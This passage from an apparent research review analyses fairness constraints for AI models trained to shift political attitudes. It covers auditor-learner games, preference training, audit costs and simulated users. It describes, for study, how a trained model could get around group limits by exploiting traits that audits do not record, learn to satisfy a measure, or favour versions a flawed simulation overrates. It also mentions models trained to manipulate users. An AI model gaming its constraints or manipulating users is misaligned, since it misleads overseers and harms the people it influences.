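where λ_g is the penalty weight on group g. The auditor sets the weights to make this score as low as possible, but their total may not exceed a cap. Its best move is to put the whole cap on the group with the largest shortfall, or to set every weight to zero if no shortfall exceeds γ.

### Two rounds of the game

Suppose half of the users in each party are religious, and an assistant can talk about politics in three ways. The first way has the same effects as the assistant in the opening example. The tolerance is 0.5 degrees and the cap is 1.

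| | Religious users | Secular users | Average | Shortfall of religious users | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | −4 | +8 | +2 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Personal stories | +6 | −3 | +1.5 | −2.25 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| Plain facts | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Round 1 has no penalties, so the learner picks jokes, which have the highest average. The auditor finds that religious users have a shortfall of 3 and puts the whole penalty on them. In round 2, jokes score 2 − (3 − 0.5) = −0.5 and stories score 1.5 − (−2.25 − 0.5) = 4.25, so the learner switches to stories. The formula raises the score for stories because they move religious users more than average.

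The auditor now checks an equal mix of both proposals, in which the assistant tells jokes to a random half of users and stories to the rest. Religious users move by an average of 1 degree and secular users by 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and religious users' shortfall is 0.375, which is within the tolerance. The best mix of the three styles would reach an average of 1.76, so two rounds have nearly solved the problem.

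The mix passes only because two unequal treatments cancel out. Half of the religious users still hear the jokes and become 4 degrees colder, and half of the secular users hear the stories and become 3 degrees colder. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, warn that any single model in such a mix may badly break the limits. They propose counting only violations, so that one model's slack cannot offset another's violation. In the example, only plain facts satisfy this stricter rule, and the average movement drops from 1.75 degrees to 1.

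### The 2018 tests on four datasets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the game on real data in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to have similar false positive rates in all groups, and compared the results with those of a method that equalises the rates for one trait at a time.

| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Did single-trait limits also protect subgroups? | Did the game settle down? |
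|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | High violent crime | No | Yes |
| Law School | 2,053 people | Passing the bar exam | Nearly | Yes |
| Adult | 2,021 people | Income of at least $50,000 | No | Poorly |
| Student | 396 people | Course performance | No | Poorly |

Single-trait limits were nearly enough on the Law School data, but the small number of protected traits in that dataset doesn't seem to be the reason. On the Adult data, which include even fewer protected traits, the single-trait method left much more subgroup unfairness than the game did.

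On Communities and Crime, the game reduced the largest size-weighted gap from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this corresponds to cutting a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points. On the Student data, the game eliminated the measured unfairness and raised error by 2 percentage points. The smallest gap the single-trait method reached was 0.002, and its error rose by more than 3 points.

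The researchers measured all these results on the same data they had used for training, so the gaps might be larger among new people. Their auditor also relied on linear regression, which can miss the group with the largest gap. To check for this, they ran a separate test on Communities and Crime with only two traits, the percentages of black and white residents, and examined 400 groups one by one. After 1,301 rounds, the largest gap had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

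Training did not move steadily toward that result. The first classifier wrongly labelled communities as violent more often when they were mostly white than when they were mostly black. The bias had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13, and then the swings gradually became smaller. On the Adult data, the game had still not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

The theory does not guarantee faster progress. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game reaches a nearly optimal mix in a limited number of rounds, but their formula puts that limit at more than six million rounds for 2,000 people and an accuracy of 0.1. The tests used a simpler version, which the theory guarantees only in the long run. They also capped penalties at 10. With that cap, the theorem on capped penalties allows a gap to exceed the tolerance by 0.1, which is about four times the original gap on Communities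 and Crime, so it did not guarantee the experimental success on that dataset.

### Group limits in language-model training

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences between two answers to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If different groups prefer different answers, the reward model mostly learns the majority's preferences. In a controlled test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) kept each group's preferences separate. This reduced the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and overall accuracy also rose.

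Researchers have put group limits at several points in this process. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train the reward model itself with penalties much like those in the game. The reward model has to predict people's choices about equally well for every group, including intersections such as married Asian women. Comparing every pair of groups would be slow, so the method compares each group with one reference group. For 480 groups, this takes 479 comparisons instead of 114,960. But two groups that are each within 1 point of the reference group can be 2 points apart.

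Choi and colleagues tested three small models on questions designed to expose stereotypes. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, Gemma-2-2b's bias score fell from 14.73 to 6.81, and the other two models improved less. The comparison was with the original language models, so some of the gain may come from the reward training in general. They also prove that a fairer reward model should lead to a fairer language model, up to an error that grows as the smallest group shrinks. Their experiments do not test this, because they used the reward model only to choose among answers, not to retrain the language model.

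Another approach is to train for the worst-served group. *TPO* (2026) does this with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim to serve each listed group almost as well as the best mix of answers for that group would. They measure the loss by "distortion", the satisfaction a group would get from its best mix, divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that ignores groups.

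Adding groups to the list hardly increases the data this method needs, unless the groups are small. A group that makes up 2% of users requires about 25 times as much data overall as one that makes up half. The developer also has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, during and after training. *C2PO* (2025) describes the expense of labelling people by group as a common problem with fairness methods for preference training.

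Eaton and colleagues apply the game to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Their auditor looks for the group that has received the least, and the learner then earns extra reward whenever that group benefits. They tested the method on a program that moves around a small network and collects rewards for different groups. Within a few rounds, every group received at least the required minimum. They ran 500 simulated episodes per round to measure this. They name training on human feedback as a future application.

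These methods equalise how well a model predicts or satisfies preferences, which is different from how far it moves attitudes. If a reward model correctly predicts that jokes will cool religious users by 4 degrees and warm secular users by 8, it is equally accurate for both groups, but training on its average prediction still favours jokes. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) comes closer to what a civic reward would need, because it defines a reward model as fair if the average reward is nearly equal across social groups. If the reward is the predicted movement, this definition requires the average predicted movement to be nearly equal across groups.

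### New measurements in every round

A classifier's decisions are easy to recalculate on stored data, so thousands of rounds require only computing time. But an assistant's effects on attitudes have to be measured on people again whenever training changes the assistant. An audit that can detect a 2-point gap between two equal groups takes about 12,600 participants per issue. Repeating it for the 1,301 rounds of the Communities and Crime test would take more than 16 million.

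A developer could run only a few rounds, which creates two further problems. If the early rounds swing back and forth as they did in 2018, participants will talk to versions of the assistant that treat their group worse than the original did. The auditor may also react to noise, because with 12,600 people and 56 groups, chance alone can easily produce an apparent size-weighted gap of about 0.3 points. If the tolerance were smaller than that, training would keep correcting gaps that don't exist.

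One way to avoid repeated rounds is to choose among fixed versions of the assistant. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. The researchers scored answers to medical and financial questions under 55 prompts, for 24 groups of questions that differed in language, apparent knowledge and other traits. A short calculation then found the mix of prompts with the best result for the worst-served group, while keeping average quality within 0.5% of the best single prompt. Compared with using no system prompt, the mix improved the worst-served group's score by 13.7% and the average by 13.1%.

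For a civic reward, the developer would measure each prompt's effect on people once. Testing five prompts would take about 37,800 participants if each prompt had 6,300 users and all five shared a control group of the same size. Xu and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the data used to choose the weights, so the developer would need to test the chosen mix on new people. Prompts also change a model less than training does, so they would probably affect people less.

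### Simulated users

Language models that simulate users would be much cheaper than human participants. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to train their manipulative models. A developer could also use a predictor trained on past conversations, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built. Either could provide a measurement after every round, but the subgroup limits would then apply to simulated movement.

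A simulation that is right on average can still be wrong about groups. If simulated users all react like a typical user, whatever their religion, the auditor will find no religious gap, however large the real one is. If the simulation instead exaggerates the difference between groups, training can create a gap. Suppose an assistant moves all real users by 3 points, but the simulation shows religious users moving by 1 point and secular users by 5. The learner adjusts the assistant until both simulated groups move by 3 points. If the simulation correctly predicts how much the adjustment changes each group's movement, real religious users now move by 5 points and real secular users by 1.

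The developer can check the simulation by comparing its gaps with gaps measured in people. If its size-weighted gaps are wrong by at most 0.4 points and the tolerance is 1 point, the learner should keep the simulated gaps below 0.6 points. But this margin applies only to assistants similar to those tested, and training changes the assistant. Training also favours versions that look good in the simulation, including those for which the simulation is wrong, so the checks with people have to continue throughout training.

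### An assistant that moves nobody

Kearns and colleagues assume that the learner can always choose a constant classifier, which makes the same decision about everyone and therefore satisfies every limit. The equivalent for a civic reward is an assistant that refuses to discuss politics, or discusses it so blandly that nobody changes their mind. Suppose the assistant in the example could only tell jokes or refuse. In round 2, refusing would score 0 − (0 − 0.5) = 0.5 and telling jokes would score −0.5, so the learner would refuse.

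This is a good result if a company wants its assistant to leave policy positions alone, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to make people warmer toward their opponents. When training for balanced text, Phan and colleagues avoided the same problem by also rewarding helpfulness.

The developer could instead set a minimum for each group, as Eaton and colleagues do. Requiring every group to warm by at least 1 degree would rule out refusal and avoid holding one group back just to match another. However, it would allow secular users to warm by 20 degrees while religious users warm by 1.

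### Less room for the reward, and traits nobody measures

Every additional limit can reduce the movement an assistant can achieve. When Eaton and colleagues raised the minimum for each group, the total reward fell. In the earlier example about effort, requiring young and old people to move equally would lower the achievable average from 3.4 points to 3. Fairness requires some loss, but the less reward the limits permit, the more a model gains by getting around them.

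The learner can still get around the limits because the game lets it use traits that the auditor cannot see. An assistant learns many things from conversation that no survey records. Suppose that lonely users are as easy to move as the young were in the effort example, that age makes no difference, and that 40% of every age group in each party is lonely. The solution that takes the least effort moves lonely users by 5 points and everyone else by 1.7. Each party and each age group still moves by about 3 points on average, so limits on party and age don't prevent this.

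To check whether a model is removing inequality or shifting it to other traits, developers can record some traits that they use only in audits. If the gaps on these traits grow while the gaps covered by the limits shrink, the model is probably shifting the inequality. Once a developer adds such a trait to training, it no longer serves as a check, and the audit needs a new trait.

### Monitoring without training on the results

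The simplest alternative is to measure movement regularly but keep the measurements out of training. Hewitt and colleagues recommend their benchmark for this use. They advise investigating large differences individually, because a model may influence people in a better way than organised discussion does, and penalising that would be a mistake. They are especially worried about differences that benefit the model's developer.

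With monitoring, a person can investigate why a gap arose. In the earlier example about postal votes, the cause was harmless, but an automatic penalty would discourage the assistant from correcting the false belief. Monitoring also takes one audit per release instead of one per training round, and the model can't learn to satisfy the measure.

Monitoring does not close a gap by itself, because a company can publish the gap and release the assistant anyway. If the company also keeps the civic reward, training continues to favour the people who are easiest to influence, and the audit only records the result. Monitoring therefore works better for an assistant trained without a civic reward.

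Audit results can also influence development. If a company audits several versions and releases the one with the smallest measured gap, that measurement will probably understate the true gap, for the same reason that a search for the worst group overstates its gap. The company needs to audit the chosen version again, with new participants, before it reports a figure.

### Constraining answers instead of effects

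A developer can also require an assistant's answers to be balanced, as Phan and colleagues did without human participants. This is fast enough to repeat in every training round. It also avoids collecting data on anyone's religion, since the developer can write pairs of requests that differ only in whether the person asking sounds devout or secular. The 24 groups in the experiment by Xu and colleagues likewise described questions rather than real users.

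The developer needs a reliable judge of the answers. In the financial part of that experiment, the AI judge and a trained annotator gave exactly the same rating to 80% to 92% of 250 answers, depending on the quality they were rating. They rated qualities such as completeness, which an expert can check against a list. It is harder to judge whether a joke about politics feels condescending to religious people, and a developer would probably have to ask religious readers.

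Even with a reliable judge, limits on answers prevent only obvious slant and unequal help. The joking assistant could give everyone the same answers and pass any comparison of them.

### Limiting personalisation on political topics

The assistant could ignore what it remembers about a user whenever the conversation turns to politics. This would prevent it from using stored information to argue opposite sides with religious and secular users. If Coppock is right about parallel persuasion, that practice is an important source of unequal shifts in opinion. Auditors can easily test compliance by asking the same question with memory on and off, as the Princeton audit did. The small average gains from tailoring suggest that most users would lose little.

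The rule is harder to apply within a conversation. A user who mentions their church has revealed their religion, and an assistant that ignored the remark would be strange to talk to. Someone also has to decide which topics are political. School prayer clearly is, but vaccines and farmland prices are less clear-cut. Like limits on answers, the rule does not address a style that is used with everyone but appeals to one group and irritates another.

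Limiting personalisation can also rule out the best outcome for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user, each of whom likes only one of two possible answers. Any fixed mix of the answers satisfies people half the time on average, while an assistant that knows each user's type can always satisfy them. Similarly, if the assistant told stories to religious users and jokes to secular ones, religious users would become 6 degrees warmer and secular users 8. The average would be 7 degrees, compared with 1.75 for the random mix, and the shortfall of religious users would be exactly 0.5 degrees, which the tolerance still allows. But the assistant would have to know or guess each user's religion and choose how to persuade them based on it, and a later version could use the same ability to push the two groups apart.
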